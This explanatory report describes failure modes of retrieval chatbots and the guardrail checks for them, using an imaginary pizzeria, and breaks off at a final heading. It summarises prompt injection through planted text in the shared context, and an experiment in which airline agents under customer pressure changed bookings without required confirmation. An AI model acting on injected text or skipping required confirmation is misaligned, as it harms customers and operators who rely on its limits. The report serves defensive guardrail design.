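# How chatbots and retrieval-based assistants fail, and the guardrail checks meant to catch each failure

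## How a retrieval chatbot works and where it can be checked

A retrieval chatbot uses a store of documents to answer questions in ordinary language. Companies use these chatbots for customer support on their websites and internally to search manuals and policies. A large language model (LLM) writes the replies. It is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one token, or word fragment, at a time.

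A model on its own is poorly suited to this work because its knowledge stops changing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news among the things it would lack. Models invent answers when asked about such things. Further training on the company's documents is often impossible because it requires access to the model's internal parameters, which many vendors don't share. Where it is possible, it can damage abilities the model already had.

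Most developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds relevant passages in the document store, called the knowledge base, and gives them to the model with the question. RAG makes chatbots less likely to invent facts, but they still sometimes do, and they still misstate their documents, promise things the company does not offer, stray off topic and leak personal data. Developers usually respond by adding guardrails. A guardrail is an automatic pass-or-fail test, called a check, together with what the system does when the check fails, such as blocking the text, masking part of it, rewriting it or handing the conversation to a person.

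### One question, from customer to reply

Rajpal's *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails* (2024), a short course from DeepLearning.AI, uses an imaginary pizzeria called Alfredo's Pizza Cafe as its example. The shop's knowledge base is a folder of made-up documents covering its staff, menu, directions, payment methods and current offers. Customers can ask the support bot about the menu, their website accounts, delivery times and closely related topics.

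The bot also has a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which go to the model with every conversation. The blogger cbarkinozer (2024) reproduced the prompt's seven instructions in course notes of the same title. The bot must not discuss other pizza chains or restaurants, answer questions unrelated to the shop, or make up or infer information that the knowledge base does not state. When the knowledge base has no answer, the bot should say so politely and offer a human representative.

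*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes the standard procedure for preparing the documents, which starts before any customer arrives. A program cuts the documents into passages, often called chunks. A second model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The vectors go into a searchable index. Tang and colleagues note that the simplest way to cut the documents, using a window of fixed length, breaks off mid-thought. A passage can easily contain a discount without the sentence that limits it to Tuesdays.

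Suppose a customer asks whether the shop takes cards. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the system compares it with the vector *c* of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, *q·c* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, where *k* is a small number the developer sets.

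A plain top-*k* search returns *k* passages whether or not any of them helps. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a question about revenue growth brings back the two figures needed and, in third place, a sentence about the company's headquarters in Zurich. If the right passage, such as the sentence about cards, is missing from the *k*, the model cannot make up for its absence, however capable it is.

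The system then combines the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's question into one input, and the model writes a reply. In the simplest chatbots, the reply goes straight to the customer. In others, it goes to software, for instance as a request to cancel an order or issue a refund. Many recent systems are agents, which Tang and colleagues distinguish from pipelines by who controls the sequence of steps. The designer of a pipeline fixes the sequence in advance, while in an agent the model's output determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. Both have the same stages, so a developer can attach checks to those stages in either design.

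### Four places for a check

Rajpal's lesson *What are guardrails* describes guardrails as secondary checks, with one group before the model to check its input and another after it to check its output. *Guardrail Types*, from the documentation of NVIDIA's guardrail library, divides the path from input to output into more stages. A retrieval chatbot can usefully be checked at four points: the user's message, the retrieved passages, the draft reply, and any action before the system carries it out.

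A check on the user's message runs before the model does. It can reject a question about politics, or mask a phone number before the shop sends the message to the outside company that hosts the model. It cannot catch a bad answer to a harmless question, because the model has not yet written the reply.

Checks on the retrieved passages are less common. They can remove an outdated menu or an employee's private number before the model repeats it. They are also the natural way to test whether the search found anything relevant.

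A program can compare the model's statements with the retrieved passages only once the model has drafted a reply, so most checks for unsupported statements and false promises run at this stage. NVIDIA lists fact checking and removing sensitive data among the uses of checks at this stage, and says that input and output checks are the two most common kinds.

The last point exists only in chatbots that can take actions. A shop bot that can issue refunds, for example, needs a check there because a correction in the next message does not recover the money. NVIDIA's library also has dialog rails, which steer a conversation over several turns and so don't belong to any single point.

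The test itself may be a simple search for a pattern, a small trained classifier or a second call to a language model.

### Why the system prompt does not enforce its rules

The pizzeria's system prompt already forbids much of what could go wrong, but checks are still needed because the model can produce a reply that breaks the prompt's rules. The prompt is text at the start of the same input that holds the passages and the question. It makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

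Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested how reliably a model follows such a request. The experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays an airline customer and another plays the airline's agent, with tools for changing bookings. The airline's policy, stated in the prompt, requires the agent to describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. With cooperative customers, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule in all 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then instructed every simulated customer to complain at the first request for confirmation, tell the agent to get on with it, and say yes only if asked again. Under this fairly ordinary pressure, the Haiku agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent built on OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

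Sikaroudi also tested a version that enforced the rule outside the model. A small program withheld every tool that alters a booking until the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Unconfirmed changes fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the program and the count used the same test for a yes. Task success is more informative, because a strict rule could easily have kept the agent from completing tasks. The Haiku agent completed 105 of 128 runs with the restriction and 112 without it, while gpt-4.1 completed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without. Neither difference is statistically significant.

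Operators who judge a chatbot only by results can miss changes it made without confirmation. In the first round of Haiku runs under pressure, 13 tasks contained an unconfirmed change, and the benchmark gave 8 of them full marks because the booking ended up as expected. The pressure runs covered one airline scenario and two models, neither among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates may differ for other systems.

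Long prompts create a different problem because models can fail to follow every rule in them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once, all checkable by a program, such as word counts and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced a single reply that obeyed them all. This standard is severe, since a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in only about 1.7% of its replies. The pizzeria's prompt has only seven instructions, but a large company's prompt could reach 80 if it grows by a line after every complaint.

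The wider research is mixed. In the studies that *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reviews, ranking instructions by priority can make a model's behaviour more consistent, but models sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction anyway, and they may follow instructions less reliably over long conversations or when guidelines conflict. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that a prompt's effect can't be judged from its wording and has to be tested. A system prompt is still worth writing because it takes little effort and works most of the time, but it is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard for rules whose breach would cost money or break the law.

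The shared input also creates a security problem. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that "instructions and data share one channel, the context window". Text that someone plants in a message or document can therefore act as an instruction, redirect the model and cause any failure the chatbot is capable of. Security specialists call this prompt injection, a term that also covers ordinary input that has the same effect unintentionally. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to assume that such text will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

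### The failures and the rules that would catch them

Prompt injection is a cause of failures, so this report does not list it separately. Most of the failures listed also happen without anyone intending harm.

| Failure | What the user sees | Where it arises | Rule that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without evidence | A confident answer to a question the documents do not cover | The search finds nothing useful and the model answers anyway | If no retrieved passage answers the question, the reply must say so |
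| Unsupported statement | A detail that the documents contradict or do not contain | The model's writing of the reply | Every factual statement must follow from a retrieved passage |
| False promise | A price, refund or discount the company does not offer | The model's writing, or an outdated passage | Every price and commitment must match the company's current terms |
| Off-topic reply | Help with something unrelated to the business | An out-of-scope request that the model goes along with | Request and reply must fall within the permitted topics |
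| Reply that misses the question | A correct statement about something else | The search, or the model's reading of the question | The reply must answer the question the user asked |
| Leak of personal or confidential data | Another person's details or internal information; sometimes nothing, if the leak is into a log | User message, passages or reply | Protected data must not reach anyone without a right to it |
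| Harmful or offensive reply | Abuse, or dangerous advice | The model's writing, often after a provocative message | The reply must contain nothing from a list of banned kinds of content |
| Commercially damaging reply | Praise or criticism of a competitor | The model's writing, often after a request to compare | The reply must not discuss named competitors |
| Unapproved action | A changed order or booking the customer did not confirm | A tool call by the model | No change without explicit confirmation |

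Some rules are much easier for a program to test than others. A program can check a response for competitors' names using a short list, but deciding whether a statement "follows from" a passage requires judging meaning, and two careful readers may disagree.

OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026, drawing on thousands of recorded incidents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists the risks in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of a model's output.

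The OWASP risks only partly overlap with the failures above. Sensitive information disclosure corresponds to leaks, and hidden context exposure is a leak of a system prompt or similar internal text. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP also warns against using such hidden text as the only means of enforcing a policy. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, which lets a mistaken sentence become an unapproved action. Misinformation covers answers without evidence, unsupported statements and most false promises.

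Several OWASP entries concern the systems around the chatbot, such as tampered models or runaway computing bills, and checks on individual messages do little about those. Other failures, such as a bot reviewing pickup trucks or recommending the pizzeria across the road, don't clearly fit the OWASP list because they embarrass the shop without breaching its security. The ranking also reflects both how often problems occur and how much they concern experts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on incident counts alone, prompt injection would drop out of the top ten, while misinformation would rank among the leading risks. OWASP explains that teams already work hard against injection, so fewer successful cases reach public records. That may well be right, but the incident counts can't confirm it.

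### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can err by letting a real failure through or by flagging something acceptable. Take an invented case in which the shop bot writes 1,000 replies, people read them all and find 50 real failures, and an automatic check gives these results:

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable reply | 95 | 855 | 950 |
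| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

The precision is low because failures are rare. If the bot improved until only 10 replies in 1,000 were bad, the same check, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag 8 real failures and 99 acceptable replies, and its precision would drop to about 7%. A vendor's precision figure from a test set that is half failures is therefore a poor guide to the check's precision in a shop where failures are rare. Most checks also produce a score with an adjustable threshold, and lowering the threshold to raise recall usually raises the false-positive rate too.

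In Sikaroudi's airline experiment, an automatic test for a missing "yes" flagged 49 booking changes in two sets of runs, and Sikaroudi read the customer message before each one. In 47 cases the customer had plainly not confirmed. In the other two the customer had written "go ahead", which a reasonable person might accept as confirmation. Counting those two as errors gives a precision of 96%. Recall is still unknown because Sikaroudi read only the messages for flagged changes. The test would have missed a change made after a customer wrote "yes, but not that one", for example. Estimating recall requires reading a sample of the cases the test did not flag, and rarer failures require a larger sample.

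## Turning an unwanted behaviour into a rule a program can check

A company usually starts from a complaint, such as one about a bot quoting the wrong price, and wants to prevent the same mistake. A program can't test for the mistake until someone decides what text it should read, what it should compare the text with and what counts as a failure.

A checkable rule has five parts: the text or action to inspect, the evidence to compare it with, the test, the threshold for failure, and the response when the test fails. Here are three rules that Alfredo's pizzeria might write:

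| Part | Prices | Political questions | Order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or action | The draft reply | The customer's message | The bot's request to change an order |
| Evidence | The menu table | Labelled examples of political and ordinary messages | The customer's latest message |
| Test | Does each price equal the listed price? | How closely does the message resemble the political examples? | Does the message contain an explicit yes? |
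| Threshold | One mismatch | A score above 0.8 | No yes |
| Response | Regenerate the reply, then hand over to a person | Block, with a polite refusal | Ask the customer to confirm |

"Be accurate" leaves all five parts undefined. Without knowing which statements to check or which source to check them against, two people could reach different verdicts on the same reply. "Every price in the reply equals the price in the menu table" is much easier to test, because a short program can find each amount in the reply, match it to an item and compare it with that item's price in the table.

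Even the price rule needs refinement. A literal check would flag "Two Margheritas come to $24" if $24 appears nowhere in the menu, though the total may be correct. The developer could restrict the rule to prices of single items, or have the program do the multiplication. Catching wrong opening hours requires a separate rule and a separate record. In practice, "be accurate" becomes a handful of narrow rules, plus the remaining cases that require a judgement about meaning.

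The response depends on the failure. Masking suits a phone number, because the rest of the message still makes sense without it. Regenerating suits a wrong price, but if the system keeps trying until a reply passes, it will sometimes stop at one that is wrong in a way the check misses. Asking the customer makes sense when only the customer knows the answer. The developer also has to decide what happens if the check itself crashes or times out. "Failing closed" means treating the crash or timeout as a failed check, which is safer before a refund but probably excessive for a question about parking.

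### A worked case: checking the form of an order

Checking a reply's format is about as simple as a check can get. When a chatbot passes an order to the kitchen's software, it usually writes the order in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A schema is a description of which fields must be present and what each may contain. A simple one for the pizzeria might be:

```json
{
  "type": "array",
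  "minItems": 1,
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pizza": {"enum": ["margherita", "funghi", "diavola"]},
      "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20},
      "without": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
    },
    "required": ["pizza", "quantity", "without"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The validating program first tries to read the reply as JSON. It then checks that the reply is a list with at least one entry, that each entry has the three required fields and no others, that the pizza is one of the three named, that the quantity is a whole number from 1 to 20, and that "without" holds a list of words. If any step fails, the program rejects the order.

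Suppose a customer writes, "Two Margheritas, one without basil."

| Model's output | Schema check | Is the order right? |
|---|---|---|
| `[{"pizza": "margherita", "quantity": "two", "without": []}]` | Fails, because "two" is a word and not a number | No |
| `[{"pizza": "margherita", "quantity": 2, "without": ["basil"]}]` | Passes | No, both pizzas lose their basil |
| `[{"pizza": "margherita", "quantity": 1, "without": ["basil"]}, {"pizza": "margherita", "quantity": 1, "without": []}]` | Passes | Yes |

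The schema specifies only the form of the order, not what the customer wanted, so it can't distinguish the second output from the third.

Models often produce valid JSON with the wrong content. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four open models 300 restaurant orders each, with a menu of seven items and a known correct answer for every order. Each model ran once with the schema written in its prompt and once with the provider's software enforcing it. With enforcement, all four models produced valid JSON every time. The best, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of orders entirely right, against 83.0% without enforcement, a difference small enough to be chance. The weakest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0% right.

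Li's scoring is strict, since leaving out a default size counts as an error. Accepting an order that the system should never have accepted is more serious. Gemma did this in 41.7% of cases, while GPT-OSS never did. One model accepted pineapple as a burger topping although the menu didn't offer it. It also accepted fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had just ruled out dairy, and it put avocado on two bowls when the customer wanted it on only one.

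These models are small or fairly old, and current ones would probably do better with such a short list of options. But other studies also find that models can produce output in a valid format with the wrong content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best put the right values in the fields 83.0% of the time when working from text and 23.7% when working from audio. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) found the same gap and recommends reporting validity and correctness separately, although its error counts come from automatic scoring that people had not yet reviewed.

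Li advises comparing every valid order with the business's catalogue and safety rules, failing closed, and asking the customer instead of repairing safety-critical fields automatically. A catalogue check would catch the pineapple but not the avocado or the basil, because two bowls with avocado is an acceptable order. Only the customer's own sentence shows that it is wrong, so the natural check is to read the order back to the customer.

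### What each kind of check can decide

Pattern and schema checks test the form of text. They can find a competitor's name, a string of digits shaped like a phone number, or a missing field. They are fast, they give the same result every time, and a developer can see exactly why one fired.

Comparing a reply or action with a record can settle whether something is true, provided the record is correct and covers the point. This works for prices, stock, order status and refund limits. The comparison covers only what the record holds, which is why τ-bench gave full marks to unconfirmed booking changes in Sikaroudi's experiment. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives three conversations that passed the same benchmark's test but that GPT-6 Sol, a language model acting as judge, rejected. In one of them, the agent made the exchange the customer had asked for but broke the shop's policy by not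 reminding the customer to confirm that the list of items was complete. The two checks tested different rules, so a company that cares about both the outcome and the procedure needs a check for each.

A trained classifier is a smaller model that learns from labelled examples and scores how closely a message resembles those in a category, such as political questions or insults. It is useful when no list of words would cover the category. Its main weakness is that a change of policy may require new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality samples can still outperform OpenAI's own model for reading written policies.

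Entailment models are trained for a narrower task, judging whether one text follows from another. Developers mostly use them to compare replies with retrieved passages.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a text and a rule written in ordinary words, then decides whether the text breaks the rule. It can check nearly any rule that someone can write down, including "don't imply that a refund is certain", and you only have to edit the rule's wording to change it. However, the judge's verdict is also a model's output, so it may be wrong.

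### How well language models judge a single rule

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no questions about whether a text met one stated requirement. The texts were research reports and logs of coding agents at work, and people labelled every answer. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on texts that met the requirement and on texts that didn't, so always answering "yes" earns only 50%.

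The best judge on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, while human annotators scored 94.5% against the final labels. The best judge on coding logs, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, while the annotators scored 90.5%. A strong judge is therefore about as reliable as a human annotator when the rules are clear. Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that were subjective, combined several conditions or lacked a fixed reference, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. A shop's rules would need the same treatment before anyone could expect similar accuracy.

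The judges' typical mistakes were accepting partial compliance and adding conditions that the rule did not contain. In one example, the rule barred an assistant from revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to hand over a secret key, but explained the refusal by naming one of those instructions. The judge passed the reply because the key had stayed secret, even though the rule was about the instructions.

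Putting several rules in one call saves money, but it can reduce accuracy. On coding logs, every model that Peng and colleagues tested this way did worse with four or five rules per call, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. The coding logs averaged about 49,000 tokens and the reports about 7,000. A chatbot's reply is far shorter than either, so combining rules may do less harm there, but the experiment didn't test texts that short. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped a little, though it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

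"Decision models" are a newer, cheaper kind of judge that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Jev judged all 5,003 items in 29 seconds for about six cents. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much and took over 14 minutes, while Gemini cost 325 times as much. In 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four.

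The part of the test closest to a guardrail consisted of yes-or-no judgements of a health chatbot's replies. Jev agreed with the human majority on 77.1% of these, and the language models agreed on between 70.4% and 79.6%. These figures are well below those of Peng and colleagues. The reason is unclear because the models and texts differ, but it would be unwise to assume that a new rule will be 90% accurate without testing it.

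A second judge adds less protection than it might seem to. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on Jev's most confident mistakes on graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Peng and colleagues found that the overlap between the errors of three leading judges was 16.1% for research reports. They describe this as low, but two judges that were each wrong 8% of the time, independently, would share only about 4% of their combined errors. Both studies suggest that judges tend to fail on the same cases, though to very different degrees.

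### From one rule to a whole policy

Companies rarely have just one rule, and their rules often have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models could read a complete policy and list every rule that a conversation broke. Its 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot cover subjects such as privacy and fraud. Each comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules.

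In one conversation, a startup founder asks how to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. At the first level, each rule is independent of the others. The chatbot breaks one that prohibits offering anonymisation as a way around consent.

The second level adds exceptions and conditions. One exception lifts the ban on anonymisation advice if the conversation has named a strict privacy law and the chatbot warns that anonymising may not replace consent. The chatbot gave that warning, so it no longer breaks the rule. One condition adds a requirement to warn about legal penalties when the user mentions a tight deadline. The chatbot supplied sample code and recommended consulting a professional, which was enough at the first level, but it left out the warning about penalties.

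At the third level, the policy uses an invented legal framework with terms such as "Lapsed Standing", so that a model has to use the definitions it is given rather than rely on familiar ideas about safety.

A model scores on the strictest measure only if its list matches the correct one exactly. These are the results for three of the models, with the share of exact matches in percent:

| Model | Single rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar framework |
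|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the best model because it led on an average that also gives credit for near misses. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on exact matches at two of the three levels. The researchers left out cases where a model refused to answer, which made up 7.9% of GPT-5.5's cases. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, so the best scores today may well be higher.

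As with Eliav's 80 rules, a single mistake makes the whole case count as wrong, so the exact-match figures understate accuracy on individual rules. Policies at the first level average 16 rules. If a model were 96.2% accurate on each rule and its errors were independent, it would get an exact match in 0.962¹⁶ ≈ 54% of cases, which is GPT-5.5's score.

By the same arithmetic, a score of 35.3% at the second level, where policies average 28.7 rules, requires about 96.4% accuracy per rule, no lower than at the first level. Much of GPT-5.5's apparent decline could come from longer policies rather than harder ones. This estimate is rough because some of the added rules only modify others, so a model can get them right by leaving them off its list. At the third level, the implied accuracy per rule falls noticeably, to about 94%. Grok's much steeper fall at the second level also shows that exceptions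 do cause trouble for some models.

When checking a single rule, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim it had only quoted or denied. When rules had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though other details ruled it out.

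Some of the labels are also debatable. In the voice-recording conversation, one exception requires the chatbot to warn that a boss's claim of authority needs independent legal verification. The chatbot wrote that such claims "need verification" and then helped. The benchmark counts this as a breach, though many careful readers would disagree. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels over 90% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the full task.

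Judging one rule at a time helped some models a lot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a model made for reading policies, went from 2.0% to 42.3% exact matches at the second level. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.3% to 51.5% there, but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% at the first level and barely changed at the third. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had already sorted the policy so that each rule came with its relevant context. A company would have to do that sorting itself and pay for 16 to 33 calls instead of one. For a small shop, the sorting is probably worth the effort, since it mostly means writing "no refunds after 30 minutes, unless the order was wrong" as one rule instead of two.

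### Guard models that read a custom policy

A general-purpose model can act as the judge, but several groups have trained smaller models for the job. Most earlier guard models recognise a fixed list of harms learned in training. Newer ones take the operator's policy as part of their input, so the operator can change a rule without retraining the model.

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes that anyone can download. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a typical set-up, in which the written policy becomes the system message, the model reasons about the text, and its answer ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier and where speed matters less than an explained verdict.

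*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can give a quick verdict or a reasoned one. Its test set, DynaBench, includes rules such as "Never use emojis" and "Thank the customer when signing off". Zhang and colleagues object that this tests whether a model follows instructions more than whether it enforces a safety policy. The criticism is fair for a safety benchmark, but a pizzeria's rules probably look more like DynaBench's than SafePyramid's.

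A reasoned verdict takes much longer than a quick one. To avoid choosing between them, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a small model at the bank Capital One to estimate how hard each policy is to apply to a given message, and to write out its reasoning only for the hard ones. They tested it on kinds of policy it had not seen in training and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only when both are high.

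| Model | F1 on new policies (%) | Average time per message (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard policies | 88.2 | 7.45 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2 | 11.55 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.34 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-4-26B, a general model | 88.8 | 3.91 |

Selective reasoning performed as well as full reasoning and took about two-thirds as long. But it scored only 1.6 points higher than no reasoning and took nearly five seconds longer per message, which few customers would consider a good trade. Gemma-4-26B, which was not trained as a guard, was more accurate than AdaGuard and faster than either of AdaGuard's reasoning modes. AdaGuard is much smaller, though, and needs less memory.

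A model also gets credit in these scores for noticing that a message breaks some policy, even if it picks the wrong one. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately, F1 was 90.0% on easy cases and 63.5% on hard ones. AdaGuard checks only users' messages, not the chatbot's replies. Its test policies came from the same automatic process as its training data, so it could perform worse on a real company's policies.

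Another model, also called AdaGuard, checks records of what an agent did. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) used policies of up to 100 rules, and their largest version found the exact set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases, against 52.7% for GPT-5.2. These figures can't be compared with SafePyramid's, because half of the test cases broke no rule and the right answer for them was an empty list. On DynaBench, which other researchers built, GPT-5.2 was better at telling compliant cases from violations, with 83.1% accuracy against AdaGuard's 76.8%. Guard models often do best on tests that resemble their training data, so a company choosing one should first try it on its own rules and conversations.

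*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a much faster guard, a model that first picks the relevant policy from an editable tree and then judges the case against that policy alone, so it doesn't have to read every rule each time. It picked the right policy 93.1% of the time and judged safety correctly in 93.7% of 7,033 cases. The two steps together took about a quarter of a second.

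## Answering when the documents do not contain the answer

In one demonstration from Rajpal's course, the pizzeria's bot gives a customer a pizza recipe that appears in none of the shop's documents. Suppose the customer had asked how to make the shop's Margherita at home. The search might return its menu entry, an offer on large pizzas and a note about the chef, none of which gives the amount of flour or the oven temperature. But the model was trained on many pizza recipes, so it is likely to generate a plausible one.

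The recipe is unsupported, even though it may well make a good pizza, because the customer wanted Alfredo's recipe and got a blend of other people's. The same steps would produce a confident answer to "Is there milk in the dough?", where a wrong guess could put someone with a milk allergy in hospital.

The rule "decline unless the passages contain the answer" would prevent this failure. A check for it tests whether the retrieved passages answer the customer's question. If they don't, the bot says it doesn't know and offers a human representative. This check can run before the model writes anything, unlike one that compares a finished reply with the passages.

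### How the evidence goes missing

A missing document is only one way a model can end up without usable evidence. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) listed failures from three systems they had built: a tool for reading research papers, a tutor for a university course, and a biomedical test system with 4,017 documents and 1,000 questions. The pizzeria examples and the last column below are additions to their list.

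| Failure point | At the pizzeria | Can a program detect it at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content: no document has the answer | The recipe | Partly. A check can find that the passages lack the answer, but not why |
| Missed in the ranking: the right passage falls below the top *k* | The sentence about cards ranks sixth, and *k* is 5 | Partly. It looks like missing content unless the system searches again |
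| Not in context: the system finds the passage, then drops it to save space | The bot retrieves the allergen list but cuts it from the input | Yes. The program can record what it dropped and check it |
| Not extracted: the model overlooks or misreads an answer in its input | Two menus in the input give different prices | Partly, by comparing the reply with the passages |
| Wrong format | A paragraph in place of the list the customer wanted | Usually, with a pattern or schema check |
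| Incorrect specificity: too general or too detailed | "In the city centre", when the customer needs an address | Rarely, because it depends on what the customer needed |
| Incomplete | Two of the three payment methods | Partly, by looking for relevant facts the reply left out |

Cutting documents into passages badly can cause several of these failures, so it has no row of its own. Barnett and colleagues warn that some questions become unanswerable if the passages are too small, while long passages bring irrelevant text into the answer. Suppose the heading "Gluten-free bases" lands at the end of one passage and the list of pizzas at the start of the next. A question about gluten may not retrieve the list, because its passage doesn't contain the words "gluten-free". If the list is retrieved, the model gets it without the heading that explains what it is for. In the tutor, adding the file name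 and passage number to each passage helped the model find the right information.

Some of these problems have become easier to avoid since 2024. The tutor gave more accurate answers when its input limit rose from about 4,000 tokens to 8,000. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon accepts a million tokens, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. A small shop could include its whole folder of documents in every input and skip the search, so no passage would rank too low or get dropped. The model could still overlook a sentence, and the folder would still not contain the recipe.

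The list gives no frequencies, so it works better as a checklist than as a guide to what goes wrong most often. A developer also can't tell from an overall score what caused a wrong answer, because the score drops both when the search is poor and when the model misreads good passages. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proved that diagnosing a retrieval pipeline takes at least as many independent measures as the pipeline has stages. At a minimum, the shop needs to measure separately how often the search finds the right passage and how often the model uses it correctly.

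### Documents that are out of date

None of the seven failure points covers outdated documents. If last year's menu is still in the index, the search finds it and the model accurately repeats the old price. A check that compares the reply with the retrieved passages will pass that reply.

Election information goes out of date in the same way. Registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states and counties and change with every election (States United, *AI and Elections*). McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), covers a test of seven chatbots before the US midterms. According to the summary of NPR's figures in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9%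 had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

A consultancy ran the test for a non-profit group. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a total of 151,872 answers, including answers about candidates. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web version.

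Unlike NPR's 13.9% figure, the results of a different test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, separate outdated information from other mistakes. Of the answers to general questions in English, 6% were outdated, 6% were inaccurate and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Outdated information therefore accounted for about half of the answers that ISD thought could seriously mislead a voter.

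A company controls its own knowledge base, unlike the web pages that public chatbots draw on, so it can delete the old menu when it uploads the new one. It can also store an expiry date with each document and use a short program to remove expired passages before the model receives them. This works well for offers with a known last day. It doesn't help with information that changes without warning, such as opening hours during a staff shortage, which someone has to remember to update.

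### Why models guess

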